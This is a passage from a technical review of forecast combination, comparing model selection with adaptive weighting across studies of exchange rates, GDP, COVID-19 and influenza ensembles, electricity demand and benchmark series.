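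The averages of the best three and the best one use a method that Diebold, Shin and Zhang proposed in 2022. Their best-N average ranks forecasters by their mean log score over a recent window and takes a plain average of the top N. It is dynamic ensemble selection with equal weights. Because the ranking rule stays the same as N changes, it can show how many forecasters are worth keeping:

| Forecasters kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
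|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log score | −0.71 | −0.55 | −0.52 | −0.52 | −0.54 | −0.57 |

Most of the gain comes from keeping a second forecaster. Forecasters beyond the fourth assume levels too far from the true one. Bernaciak and Griffin chose the five-period window for the best-N averages in hindsight, because it gave the best results over the whole simulation. Two-layer averaging still beat the best-N averages without using hindsight.

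In further simulations, the level had a 1 per cent chance of changing each period, or a chance that rose from 1 to 2 per cent halfway through. Two-layer averaging again did better, with best scores of −0.39 and −0.42, compared with −0.45 and −0.49 for dynamic model averaging. All of these simulations have abrupt changes and a forecaster close to each new level, which favour a rule with an adjustable memory.

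### Exchange rates

Exchange rates are a harder test because economists have struggled for decades to predict them better than a random walk, which assumes that changes are unpredictable. The best model may also change over time. In Bacchetta and Van Wincoop's "scapegoat" theory, traders who cannot see why a currency has moved blame whichever economic variable looks plausible at the time, so different variables matter in different periods.

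Bernaciak and Griffin forecast nine exchange rates against the dollar one month ahead, using data from 1989 to 2020 and keeping the first ten years for training. Their small pool had 32 models that used only interest-rate differences between countries. Their large pool had 2,048 models that also used various combinations of long-term interest rates, share prices and the gold price. The log scores measure the joint density given to all nine changes:

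| Forgetting factor | Averaging, 32 models | Selection, 32 models | Averaging, 2,048 models | Selection, 2,048 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 22.04 | 21.93 | 22.07 | 21.85 |
| 0.90 | 22.11 | 21.96 | 22.17 | 21.81 |
| 0.80 | 22.08 | 22.01 | 22.22 | 21.78 |
| 0.70 | 22.01 | 22.04 | 22.18 | 21.77 |

Within each row and pool, the models and the forgetting factor are the same, and only the last step differs. Averaging scores higher in seven of the eight comparisons. Its largest advantage, 0.44, means that it gave the typical month's outcome about 55 per cent more density.

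The gap is wider in the large pool. A forgetting factor of 0.7 gives most of the influence to the last three or four months, and with 2,048 models, some will have done well by luck over such a short period. This may be why selection from the large pool works best with a long memory, although a short one works best for the small pool.

The log score somewhat favours averaging because it severely penalises forecasts that give the actual outcome a near-zero probability, and relying on one model makes such forecasts more likely. A comparison based on squared errors could have produced a smaller gap.

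Equal weighting did worse than either method, scoring 21.71 in the small pool and 20.82 in the large one, which included many poor models. Even the best single model, chosen in hindsight, scored 21.78, almost the same as the random walk's 21.77.

Two-layer averaging scored highest in both pools, with 22.16 in the small pool and 22.37 in the large one. Bernaciak and Griffin also tested the hybrid that selects one model for each forgetting factor and then averages the selected models. It scored 22.14 in the small pool, close to two-layer averaging, but 22.03 in the large one, well behind it. The average of the best four models, tested only in the small pool, scored 22.10. Its performance fell suddenly when currency markets became more volatile.

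Bernaciak and Griffin also turned the forecasts from the small pool into currency portfolios, with trading costs included. Two-layer selection earned a higher return relative to risk than one-layer selection, although their log scores were close. In this test, they compared only rules that select a single model, because mixing investment strategies would have changed the portfolio's level of risk. The results therefore don't show whether averaging would have earned more.

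### Four models that miss in the same direction

The third real-data comparison in Bernaciak and Griffin covers quarterly US inflation from 1961 to 2014, with only four models and 100 forecasts to evaluate:

| Rule | Mean log score |
|---|---|
| Bayesian predictive synthesis | 0.06 |
| Plain average of the best two or the best three | −0.01 |
| Best single model in hindsight | −0.02 |
| Dynamic model averaging, forgetting factor 0.95 | −0.02 |
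| Plain average of all four | −0.03 |
| Two-layer averaging | −0.03 to −0.04 |
| Best recent model alone | −0.06 |

Two-layer averaging lost the advantage it had in the other studies. Bernaciak and Griffin attribute this mainly to its quick reactions, which sometimes put too much weight on a model that then did badly. Ordinary Bayesian model averaging matched the total score of one of the four models to two decimal places, probably because it had put nearly all its weight on that model, which was not the best one.

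The average of the best two models beat the best single model by only about 1.6 units of log score in total over 100 quarters, which is too small a lead to support a firm ranking. The selected pair changed over time, with one pair used 49 times, another 35 times and a third 16 times.

Bayesian predictive synthesis did best because its weights do not have to be non-negative or add up to one. In some periods, no ordinary weighting of the four models could give an accurate forecast, because all four were too high or all four were too low. On six dates, the synthesis had a mean forecast above the highest of the four, which neither selection nor ordinary weighting can produce. The extra freedom did not help in the small exchange-rate pool, where the same method scored 21.60, below even the plain average.

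### A thousand networks forecasting GDP

Selection worked much better when Ballarin and colleagues used it to forecast US GDP growth one quarter ahead. Their forecasters are echo state networks, which are neural networks whose internal connections are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the final step, which turns the network's state into a forecast. Because the connections are random, two networks with the same design can differ considerably in accuracy.

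Ballarin and colleagues built 16 pools of 1,000 networks each, one for every combination of four network designs and four ways of filling a pool. The networks used 33 monthly and daily economic and financial series, with data from 1990 to 2007 for training and the 48 quarters from 2008 to 2019 for testing. In the simplest pools, the networks differed only in their random connections. In others, they also differed in how much of their previous state they carried forward, how strongly a penalty shrank the trained coefficients, or both.

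The table shows results for five of the pools. An error of 1 would match a forecast that always equals average growth in the training period:

| Design and what varies | Plain average | Rolling-error weights | Follow-the-Leader | AdaHedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network for all data (A), connections only | 0.918 | 0.915 | 0.664 | 0.711 |
| One network for all data (A), everything | 0.806 | 0.784 | 0.605 | 0.568 |
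| Separate monthly and daily networks (A), connections and penalty | 0.741 | 0.713 | 0.907 | 0.588 |
| Separate monthly and daily networks (B), connections only | 0.730 | 0.727 | 0.587 | 0.590 |
| Separate monthly and daily networks (B), everything | 0.832 | 0.802 | 0.465 | 0.484 |

A simple regression on the previous quarter's growth had an error of 0.758. AdaHedge beat the plain average in all 16 pools, by 19 to 42 per cent. Follow-the-Leader beat the plain average in 14 pools and was considerably worse in one of the other two. Each adaptive rule had a lower error than the other in eight pools.

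Rolling-error weighting is also dynamic, but it reduced error by less than 5 per cent relative to the plain average in every pool. It weights each network in inverse proportion to its mean squared error over the last four quarters. In a pool of 1,000 networks, a network with half the mean squared error of the others gets about 0.2 per cent of the weight. The rule therefore cannot put much weight on a few good networks, whereas AdaHedge can.

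The last two rows of the table show why this matters. About a fifth of the networks in the more varied pool had such a strong penalty that their forecasts stayed close to zero. Including them made the plain average less accurate. Follow-the-Leader could exclude them and benefited from the wider choice among the rest.

The weights became very concentrated in some pools. In one that used separate monthly and daily networks, AdaHedge put more than 80 per cent of the weight on five of the 1,000 networks, and the top one had over 30 per cent as early as the first quarter of 2009. Follow-the-Leader settled on one network within a year. In a pool that used one network for all the data, AdaHedge's weights stayed nearly equal until mid-2010 and never fully settled, while Follow-the-Leader kept switching networks until mid-2012.

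These results could have depended on lucky random connections, so Ballarin and colleagues rebuilt each pool 100 times. They compared the rules with a static selector, which chose one network using pre-2008 data and kept it throughout. On average, Follow-the-Leader beat the static selector by 2 to 31 per cent across all 16 types of pool, and AdaHedge beat it by 2 to 30 per cent. The plain average was worse than the static selector in all 16.

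Rebuilding the pools changes the networks, but all the results still come from the same 48 quarters, which begin with a severe recession. A few very large errors can decide which network has the lowest total error. Ballarin and colleagues tested this by capping large errors when calculating the weights. A moderate cap changed Follow-the-Leader's accuracy little, but a stricter one reduced its error by 26 per cent in one pool and raised it by 23 per cent in another. AdaHedge's error changed by less than 10 per cent in every pool.

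### How much a persistent leader explains

Follow-the-Leader may have done well on GDP because some networks stayed ahead for years, while the best exchange-rate model kept changing. This would help explain why dynamic model averaging did best in the large exchange-rate pool with a forgetting factor of 0.8, at which a year-old result counts only 7 per cent as much as the latest. Follow-the-Leader never discounts old errors, so it would be a poor choice if the best forecaster changed every few months.

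The static selector tests more directly whether accuracy persisted. If accuracy before 2008 did not predict accuracy afterwards, the network the selector chose would rank around 500th out of 1,000 in the later period. Its median rank was between 6th and 311th, depending on the type of pool. Accuracy therefore persisted in every type of pool, although the network that had been best rarely stayed the best.

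Ballarin and colleagues also ran simulations that control whether a dominant forecaster exists. The outcome depends on 30 variables, and each forecaster is a regression on a random subset of them. Some pools also contain a forecaster that knows the true equation. The table gives mean squared errors relative to the best single forecaster in hindsight, for regressions trained on 300 observations:

| Pool | Plain average | Rolling-error weights | Follow-the-Leader | AdaHedge |
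|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five variables each, plus the true equation | 1.478 | 1.436 | 1.009 | 1.009 |
| Five variables each | 0.974 | 0.963 | 1.031 | 0.988 |
| Five to 25 variables each | 1.023 | 1.007 | 1.033 | 0.982 |
| 29 variables each | 1.008 | 1.005 | 1.018 | 1.003 |

When the pool includes the true equation, equal weights raise the error by almost half, while Follow-the-Leader comes within 1 per cent of the best forecaster. Follow-the-Leader has the highest error of the four rules in every row where the true equation is missing from the pool. When each forecaster sees only five variables, averaging can beat every one of them because they miss different parts of the outcome. AdaHedge is close to the best rule in the table whether or not one forecaster dominates.

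In a separate simulation, Ballarin and colleagues generated the losses of 100 forecasters directly. Regret rose as the gap between the best forecaster and the runner-up shrank, but it barely changed when bad periods tended to follow one another. Follow-the-Leader's performance therefore depends on whether the ranking of forecasters is stable, and runs of good or bad periods need not disturb that ranking.

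Follow-the-Leader beat the plain average even in the GDP pool where the leader kept changing until 2012, with an error of 0.670 against 0.836. AdaHedge did better still, with 0.557. In the pool with an early, stable leader, the two rules' errors were closer, at 0.572 and 0.530. The changing leader seems to have hurt selection relative to adaptive weighting.

The exchange-rate and GDP results also conflict less than they first appear to. In both studies, selecting one model usually beat the plain average, and a weighting rule that could put most of the weight on good forecasters did at least about as well as selection. The studies also score different kinds of forecasts. Bernaciak and Griffin score whole probability distributions, where relying on one model is especially risky, while Ballarin and colleagues score single-number forecasts by squared error.

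### Whether past accuracy lasts

Aiolfi and Timmermann (2006), in *Persistence in forecasting performance and conditional combination strategies*, studied whether forecasting models keep their relative accuracy over time, using a large set of economic series from the G7 countries. They sorted models into groups by past accuracy and checked which group each model fell into in the next period. With four equal groups and no persistence, a model would stay in the same group about 25 per cent of the time. They found strong persistence among both the best and worst models.

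That result supports using past accuracy but doesn't require choosing a single model. Aiolfi and Timmermann proposed grouping models by past performance, averaging the forecasts within each group, estimating a weight for each group and then moving those weights towards equality. With 40 models in four groups, this leaves three free weights to estimate instead of 39. With 100 past observations, estimating the weights adds, at best, about 3 per cent to the error variance instead of about 39 per cent.

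Financial returns gave a different result. In *Relative performance persistence of financial forecasting models and its economic implications*, Poddig, Baitinger and Fieberg measured persistence in the same way for models of expected returns. Most groups of models showed some persistence, but the top group did not, and the worst models often became the best in the next period. On average, an investor would have done best by relying on models from the middle of the ranking.

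## Forecasting systems in use: epidemics and electricity demand

Tests on historical data usually include a forecast from every model for every period, and final figures to score them against. An organisation that issues forecasts every week often has neither, because teams join late, skip weeks or stop submitting, and the official figures may change after publication.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub worked under these conditions. From April 2020 it collected weekly forecasts from academic, government and industry teams and combined them for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested ways of combining the forecasts while the Hub was issuing its weekly releases, and the Hub used the results to choose its method.

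### How the Hub weighted its forecasters

Each team predicted reported cases or deaths one to four weeks ahead as a set of quantiles, which are values that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability. The Hub combined the forecasts one quantile at a time. It measured accuracy with the weighted interval score, which averages a penalty over all the quantiles. If q is the forecast for probability τ and y is the outcome, the penalty is 2(1 − τ)(q − y) when q is too high and 2τ(y − q) when it is too low. At the median, where τ is 0.5, the penalty equals the absolute error.

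A team that submitted no forecasts during a large wave would have a good average score because errors are smaller when there are few cases. Ray and colleagues therefore compare each pair of forecasters only on the forecasts that both submitted, and take the ratio of their mean scores. A forecaster's relative score, where lower is better, is the geometric mean of these ratios, scaled so that a baseline that projects the latest observed value forward scores 1.

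The weights are a softmax of the negative relative scores multiplied by a learning rate. With a learning rate of 5, relative scores of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each week, Ray and colleagues try a range of learning rates and keep the one that would have given the best combined forecasts over the training window.

The version chosen for longer testing uses a 12-week window and gives weight only to the ten forecasters with the best relative scores, so it selects forecasters and then weights them. The top ten changed a good deal over the whole period, with 31 different forecasters appearing in it for cases and 34 for deaths.

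The last step takes either a weighted mean or a weighted median of the forecasts. The weighted median is the lowest forecast at which the weights, added up from the smallest forecast, reach at least half the total. If three equally weighted forecasts are 100, 120 and 900, the mean is 373 and the median is 120. The choice mattered because teams occasionally submitted wild forecasts after software errors or faults in the data. In February 2021, for example, Ohio reported a large spike in deaths, which a revision a week later spread over earlier dates. Some forecasts issued in between were extreme, and the unweighted mean failed badly.

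By this definition, a forecaster with more than half the weight determines the median alone. A weighted median can therefore amount to selecting a single forecaster even when that forecaster's weight is well below one. The Hub's software reduces this effect by interpolating between neighbouring forecasts.

### Better for deaths, worse for cases

Performance-based weights beat equal weights for both cases and deaths from July 2020 to April 2021, while Ray and colleagues were still developing the methods. They fixed four methods on 3 May 2021 and followed them until March 2022. The second period is the stronger test because nobody could adjust the methods to suit the outcomes.

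The weights still improved forecasts of deaths. A few forecasters were consistently good, and the weighted median beat the equally weighted median in nearly every week. But for cases, the average score was worse than the equally weighted median's by about 2,005 for the weighted mean and 2,387 for the weighted median.

The forecaster that had led on case forecasts for months stopped submitting in June 2021, and much of its weight went to a second forecaster. In July, the second forecaster was the only one to predict the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It then predicted continued growth as the wave faded, and within weeks it had the worst score, even though its weights had risen during the decline. Much the same happened with a different forecaster in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

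Ray and colleagues think deaths were easier because cases rise and fall before deaths do, while cases have no comparable early signal. They also calculated in hindsight the best weights for each week. These changed so much that one week's best weights poorly predicted the next week's.

The record contains 159 local peaks in cases across the states and territories. In forecasts issued the week before a peak, the trained methods (those that use past performance) were more accurate for the peak week but overshot by much more in the following weeks. Many of the peaks came from the same national waves, so the 159 peaks amount to far fewer independent tests. The record shows clearly how the weights failed in Delta and Omicron, but two waves are too few to estimate how often the weights would fail in future waves.

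### What the Hub adopted

The Hub replaced the mean with an equally weighted median in July 2020. In November 2021, it adopted a weighted median of the top ten models for deaths. For cases and hospital admissions, it used the equally weighted median, as *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) describes. It issued a separate trained ensemble alongside that median.

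In January 2022 the Hub also capped each forecaster's weight at 0.3 in its trained ensembles. Ray and colleagues had tried caps from 0.1 to 0.5 on past forecasts. For cases, caps of 0.2 or 0.3 greatly improved the average score, mostly because of a few weeks near the peaks. For deaths, caps of 0.3 or more changed little, because the weights were rarely concentrated on one forecaster. Ray and colleagues chose the cap after seeing where the uncapped weights had failed, so this result is weaker evidence than the comparison that began in May 2021.

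A cap of 0.1 on ten forecasters forces equal weights, so the same test also compares weighting with selection alone. Equal weights on the top ten did not help for either target. In the development period, the weighted versions did about equally well however many forecasters they kept, while equally weighted subsets generally did better only when they were small. For deaths, the equally weighted median of the top five nearly matched the weighted median. Subset size seems to matter less with unequal weights because the lowest-ranked forecasters in the subset get little weight.

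Ray and colleagues also tried separate weights for each forecast horizon, which Cerqueira and Torgo had left as an open question. This slightly improved scores for forecasts one and two weeks ahead and slightly worsened them for forecasts three and four weeks ahead. With a four-week training window, only one week's four-week-ahead forecasts have known outcomes, which leaves almost no data for estimating separate weights at that horizon.

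### Later comparisons of weights and subsets

The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub began a similar collection in 2021. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) used a year of its past forecasts for five countries to test ensembles of selected forecasters. Each week they selected the three, five, eight or ten forecasters that had performed best over the previous four weeks, and weighted them either equally or in inverse proportion to their recent scores. They compared these ensembles with the equally weighted median of all available forecasts.

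Most versions scored about the same as the benchmark when averaged over the countries. Unequal weights did slightly better than equal weights on the same subset. Selection more often did worse than the benchmark for deaths, the target it had helped with in the US.

Becker and colleagues also recombined the forecasters into ensembles of every possible size. Accuracy typically improved most up to about four members and more slowly after that. Some small ensembles beat the full one, but choosing forecasters by recent scores did not reliably find them. Moreira's bus forecasts showed a similar gap between the oracle selector and a real one. The available pools were also small, and picking the best five of six forecasters is much weaker selection than picking the best five of fifteen.

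Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, applied the US Hub's softmax and its 0.3 cap to forecasts of influenza hospital admissions. The table gives national scores relative to the equally weighted median, so a value below 1 means that the weights helped:

| Rule and training window | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
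|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Weighted median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Weighted median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Weighted mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Weighted mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Weighted mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In every season, at least one weighted version beat equal weights, but nobody could have known in advance which one. The two-week weighted mean was the best in 2024–25, but two years earlier it had scored more than twice as badly as the equally weighted median.

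The results for states and territories favour weighting more strongly. Both two-week versions beat equal weights in all three seasons, by 2 to 13 per cent. With six versions and only three seasons, that could still be luck. The CDC has kept the equally weighted median as its operational method.

Weights can also be based on information other than recent scores. Ray and colleagues suggest letting them depend on conditions such as whether cases are rising, which requires records from several waves. *A disease-agnostic approach to ensemble learning for infectious disease forecasting* reports that epiFFORMA, a method that learns its weights, had a mean absolute error on average 12 per cent below that of equal weights. Mumps was the only disease on which equal weights had a lower average error.

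### Zero weight because a forecast is missing

When a forecaster in the US Hub's top ten did not submit, its weight became zero and the other weights increased in proportion. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first forecast is missing, the other two weights become 0.6 and 0.4. The combined forecast is the same as if a selector had dropped the first forecaster, even though the rule had rated it the best of the three. Counting zero weights in an operational record therefore overstates how much selection took place.

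Missing forecasts can also make a selector less accurate. When Ray and colleagues applied their top-ten rule to European data, it did worse than the equally weighted median for both cases and deaths. About half of the European forecasters covered only a few countries. The rule selected ten forecasters by their scores across all countries combined, so in many countries only a few of the ten had issued a forecast, while the equally weighted median used every available forecast. Ray and colleagues suspect this explains the poor result but did not test it.

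In the influenza study, a forecaster received weight only if it had forecasts for the current week and every week of the training window. Twenty-six teams submitted forecasts in 2022–23, but only four to nine forecasters a week qualified for the state and territory ensemble. The weighted ensemble therefore differed from the equally weighted one in membership as well as weights, and the scores alone don't show the separate effect of each.

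A forecaster's absence may still be related to its accuracy. Becker and colleagues found that, among forecasters of deaths, those with worse recent scores were slightly more likely to be missing the following week. A pool can therefore lose some of its less accurate forecasters without any rule removing them.

If a team submits several versions of a model, equal weights per model would give that team extra influence. Australia's national ensemble in 2020–22 therefore averaged the versions within each team and then weighted the teams equally, according to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*. With this method, adding or withdrawing a version did not change the other teams' weights.

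### Electricity forecasters that are silent by design

In electricity forecasting, gaps in the forecasts are often deliberate. Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues (2012), in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, combined 24 forecasters of French demand built at the electricity company EDF. Twelve were variants that differed only in how they modelled heating, so they gave no forecasts in summer, when they would have duplicated others. Another eight gave none around public holidays and at other times when EDF's engineers expected them to do badly. The engineers made this judgement of competence in advance, independently of the weighting rule.

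Total losses are misleading when forecasters are inactive in some periods. Suppose one forecaster loses 1 in each of 100 periods, and another loses 1.5 in each of the 50 periods when it is active. The second has the lower total, 75 against 100, only because it was inactive half the time. Devaine and colleagues instead give each forecaster a credit Rₖ, which is the sum of the combination's loss minus the forecaster's loss over the periods when it was active, so inactive periods don't change it. If the combination loses 1.2 in each period, the credits are 20 and −15. The active forecasters then get weights proportional to exp(ηRₖ). When every forecaster is always active, this method is the same as Hedge.

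A second rule stores a weight for each forecaster and leaves it unchanged when that forecaster provides no forecast. Suppose the stored weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third forecaster provides none. The combined forecast divides the other two weights by their sum, 0.8, to get 0.625 and 0.375. The rule then updates those two stored weights according to the forecasters' losses, keeping their sum at 0.8, and the third forecaster returns with a weight of 0.2.

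Devaine and colleagues' version of fixed share, by contrast, divides a departing forecaster's weight equally among those that are active next. When the forecaster returns, it starts with only the small share that every active forecaster receives, however long its record of accuracy. Ignoring that record is sensible only if conditions have probably changed while the forecaster was inactive.

Each rule also has a version that rewards a forecaster for improving the blend. For squared error, it replaces the credit in each active period with

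2(ŷ − y)(ŷ − fₖ).

Suppose the combined forecast is 12, the outcome is 10 and one forecaster said 6. The forecaster's squared error is 16 and the combined forecast's is 4, so the forecaster's ordinary credit is 4 − 16 = −12. The new credit is positive, at 2 × 2 × 6 = 24, because giving this forecaster a little more weight would have moved the combined forecast towards the outcome.

### How much the changing weights gained

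The French test covers 320 days in 2007–08, with forecasts issued at noon for each half hour of the following day. Devaine and colleagues left out public holidays and the winter break, so the test omits some of the hardest days. A second test uses 35 forecasters of Slovak demand between 11:00 and noon over three years. The table gives the square root of the mean squared error, with each rule choosing its own settings from past results as it went along:

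| Method | France (GW) | Slovakia (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single forecaster in hindsight | 0.782 | 30.4 |
| Plain average of active forecasters | 0.724 | 31.1 |
| Best fixed combination in hindsight | 0.683 | 29.2 |
| Softmax, individual losses | 0.724 | 30.7 |
| Softmax, credit for improving the blend | 0.640 | 28.4 |
| Fixed share, individual losses | 0.658 | 27.8 |
| Fixed share, credit for improving the blend | 0.623 | 28.5 |
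| Oracle selector | 0.223 | 9.4 |

The best changing weights had 14 per cent less error than the plain average in France and 11 per cent less in Slovakia. They also beat the best fixed combination, by 9 per cent in France and 5 per cent in Slovakia, even though that combination was chosen with hindsight. (For the best fixed combination in France, the paper's text gives 0.696 instead of 0.683.) In France, they also made large errors less often than the best single forecaster or the best fixed combination did.

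The figures for single forecasters are less comparable, because each covers only the periods when that forecaster was active. French forecasters tended to be active when demand was hard to predict, which raised their errors. In Slovakia, some good forecasters were inactive at difficult times, which lowered their errors. The fixed combinations have a milder form of the same problem, since a period counts for more when the active forecasters hold more of the combination's weight. The figures for the plain average and the changing weights count every period equally.

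In the French results, the softmax of individual losses matched the plain average's error of 0.724 when the learning rate was very low. A moderate rate lowered the error to 0.718, and a very high rate, which brings weighting close to selection, raised it to 0.784. The learning rates with the best worst-case guarantees were so low that the rules behaved almost like the plain average.

### The 2020 lockdown

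France's first COVID-19 lockdown changed electricity demand within days. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) added six forecasters to an existing pool of six at the start of the lockdown. One of the new forecasters treated every day as a Saturday. The new forecasters had no track record, so each started with a weight of 1/12. The existing forecasters shared the other half of the total weight in proportion to their previous weights.

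| Error in MW | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|
| Best single forecaster in hindsight | 1,902 | 854 |
| Saturday forecaster alone | 3,970 | 4,616 |
| Changing weights without the Saturday forecaster | 2,014 | 745 |
| Changing weights with the Saturday forecaster | 1,636 | 766 |

The Saturday forecaster had the largest error of the twelve in the first month, yet including it cut the combination's error by 19 per cent. The others predicted too much demand, and it offset this shared bias by predicting too little. The least accurate COVID-19 model in Massachusetts also offset a bias that the other models shared. Once the other demand forecasters had adapted, including the Saturday forecaster made the combination slightly worse.

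Obst and colleagues used a weighting rule called ML-Poly. Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, use a form of it that weights each forecaster in proportion to its total credit for improving the blend and gives zero weight to any forecaster whose credit is not positive. This zero reflects performance, unlike the zero for a missing forecast, so the rule selects and weights forecasters in a single step.

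One study used dynamic weights to combine seven forecasters of daily French electricity demand, which were trained on data up to 2018 and then left unchanged. From January 2019 to January 2021, the combined forecast had an error of 1,004 MW, compared with 1,298 MW for the best single forecaster. During the 56 days of lockdown, the corresponding errors were 2,453 MW and 3,201 MW. Reweighting could not remove the error that all seven forecasters shared.

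Wang, Goude and Yao then added 16 correction forecasters. Each regresses recent demand on the seven forecasts, with its own memory length, and can produce a forecast outside the range of those seven. This lowered the error to 1,086 MW during the lockdown and 656 MW overall.

Both studies analyse the same lockdown, so the second does not independently confirm that such rules cope with sudden change. Both also used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so their errors are smaller than they would have been in operation. Reweighting also helped in the 441 days before the lockdown, when the changing weights on the original seven forecasters had an error of 691 MW, compared with 947 MW for the same single forecaster.

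## Benchmarks over many time series

In a study of a single quantity, a few unusual months, such as a lockdown or the start of a new wave, can decide the result. Benchmarks reduce that risk by testing the same rules on dozens or thousands of series. They also show whether a rule helps on most series or does well on average only because of a few.

### Predicting each forecaster's error

The Arbitrated Dynamic Ensemble weights forecasters by their predicted next errors. Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues (2018), in *Arbitrage of forecasting experts*, tested it on 62 series with a pool of 50 forecasters. Each forecaster predicts the next value of a series from its recent values and a few summary statistics, such as the local trend and the spread. A companion model, called an arbiter, predicts the forecaster's error from the same inputs.

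An arbiter needs to learn from its forecaster's errors on unseen data. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore divide the training data into ten consecutive blocks. They train the forecasters on the first block and record their errors on the second, then train on the first two and record the errors on the third, and so on. A version whose arbiters learned only from errors made after forecasting had begun did worse, probably because they had few errors to learn from at first.

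Each forecast then takes three steps. The first is to form a committee from the half of the pool with the lowest mean absolute error over the last 50 observations. Cerqueira and colleagues drop only half because a forecaster with average accuracy may quickly become useful when conditions change.

The second step weights the committee by the arbiters' predicted errors. If êₖ is the predicted error of forecaster k and M is the largest predicted error in the committee, the weight is

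wₖ = (M − êₖ) / Σⱼ (M − êⱼ).

Predicted errors of 1, 2 and 4 give weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. With forecasts of 10, 12 and 20, the combined forecast is 10.8. The forecaster with the largest predicted error always gets zero weight, even when the errors are nearly equal. Predicted errors of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 would give weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

The third step corrects for redundancy. It ranks the forecasters by weight and moves some of each one's weight to every forecaster ranked above it. The amount moved is r wᵢ wⱼ, where r is the correlation between the two forecasters' recent forecasts. If r is 0.9 for the first two forecasters, 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.216 moves from the second to the first. The weights become 0.816 and 0.184, and the forecast falls to 10.37. Cerqueira and colleagues write that a forecaster fully correlated with those above it ends up with no weight, but by their formula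 the second forecaster would still have a weight of 0.16 if r were 1.

This correction uses correlations between forecasts, whereas the variance-minimising weights use correlations between errors. Two good forecasters of the same series usually produce highly correlated forecasts because both follow the series. Their errors may still offset each other, so the correction can reduce the weight of a forecaster that improves the combined forecast.

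### Keeping all the forecasters, half of them or one

The 62 series include water use, bike rentals, solar radiation and river flows. Cerqueira and colleagues tested each method on 15 overlapping periods per series. They count a draw when two methods' errors differ by no more than 1 per cent of the plain average's error. The table compares the full method with its variants and with other rules that use the same 50 forecasters:

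| Alternative | Full method wins | Draws | Full method loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight all forecasters by predicted error | 25 | 34 | 3 |
| Pick the one with the lowest predicted error | 50 | 11 | 1 |
| Leave out the redundancy correction | 8 | 53 | 1 |
| Plain average of the best recent half | 13 | 45 | 4 |
| Weight all forecasters by recent error | 24 | 35 | 3 |
| Pick the one with the lowest recent error | 59 | 2 | 1 |
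| Plain average of all forecasters | 35 | 24 | 3 |

The variants in the first two rows differ in how many forecasters they keep. Dropping half the pool before weighting helped on 25 series and rarely hurt, while relying on a single forecaster was worse on 50. If we count only differences with a probability above 95 per cent, the full method beat the keep-all variant on 16 series and lost on one, and it beat the pick-one variant on 24 and lost on one. Keeping all the forecasters had a better average rank than picking one.

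Picking one forecaster did badly whether it was chosen by predicted error or by recent error, so the arbiters alone don't explain the poor result. The arbiters also add little once the weaker half of the forecasters is dropped. A plain average of the half with the lowest recent error matched the full method on 45 series, which suggests that much of the method's accuracy comes from dropping poor forecasters.

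The 62 series are not independent tests, because ten are share prices of aerospace companies and 13 are air-quality and weather readings from one Italian city.

On the 33 longest series, Cerqueira and colleagues also varied the share of forecasters kept, from 10 to 90 per cent, and the window for judging them, from 3 to 600 observations. Shares in the middle of the range worked best. The window's length made little difference unless it was extremely short. In another test, larger pools were generally more accurate, but adding forecasters beyond about 50 brought negligible gains.

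The redundancy correction did not work as well with most other rules. It improved weights based on recent errors on 27 series and worsened them on four. With fixed share, it helped on one series and hurt on 41, possibly because it shifts weight towards the leaders, which fixed share already favours.

### Choosing again only after an alarm

Most selectors choose again for every forecast or at regular intervals. Saadallah, Priebe and Morik, in *A Drift-based Dynamic Ensemble Members Selection using Clustering for Time Series Forecasting*, do so only when the relation between the forecasts and the series seems to have changed. They measure each forecaster's distance from the series as

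d = √((1 − r)/2),

where r is the correlation between its recent forecasts and the outcomes. The distance is 0 when the two move together perfectly and 1 when they move in opposite directions. An alarm sounds when a summary of these distances moves away from its reference value by more than

ε = √(R² ln(1/δ)/(2W)),

where R is the range of the measure and W is the length of the window. This threshold is the Hoeffding bound. It limits how far an average of W independent observations should stray by chance, and δ is the probability of a larger deviation. Saadallah and colleagues list δ as 0.95, which makes for a very sensitive alarm. With R = 1 and a window of 50, the threshold is 0.023, compared with 0.17 for a δ of 0.05.

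After an alarm, the method selects the half of the pool whose forecasts correlate best with the series. It groups these forecasters by how similar their recent forecasts are, and keeps the one nearest the centre of each group. At most about seven forecasters from a pool of 30 can remain. The selected forecasters stay the same until the next alarm, but their weights keep changing with their recent errors.

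Correlation ignores constant bias, so a forecaster that is always 5 too high has a perfect score. The error-based weights can later reduce its influence, but they cannot restore a more accurate forecaster that it displaced.

Saadallah and colleagues compared the method with others on 16 series. A rank of 1 is the best of 18 methods, and their own method's average rank was 2.3:

| Alternative | Drift-triggered method wins | Loses | Alternative's average rank |
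|---|---|---|---|
| Weight all forecasters by recent error | 16 | 0 | 13.8 |
| Plain average | 15 | 1 | 10.4 |
| Fixed share | 15 | 1 | 9.5 |
| ML-Poly | 14 | 2 | 7.2 |
| Exponential weights | 15 | 1 | 6.3 |
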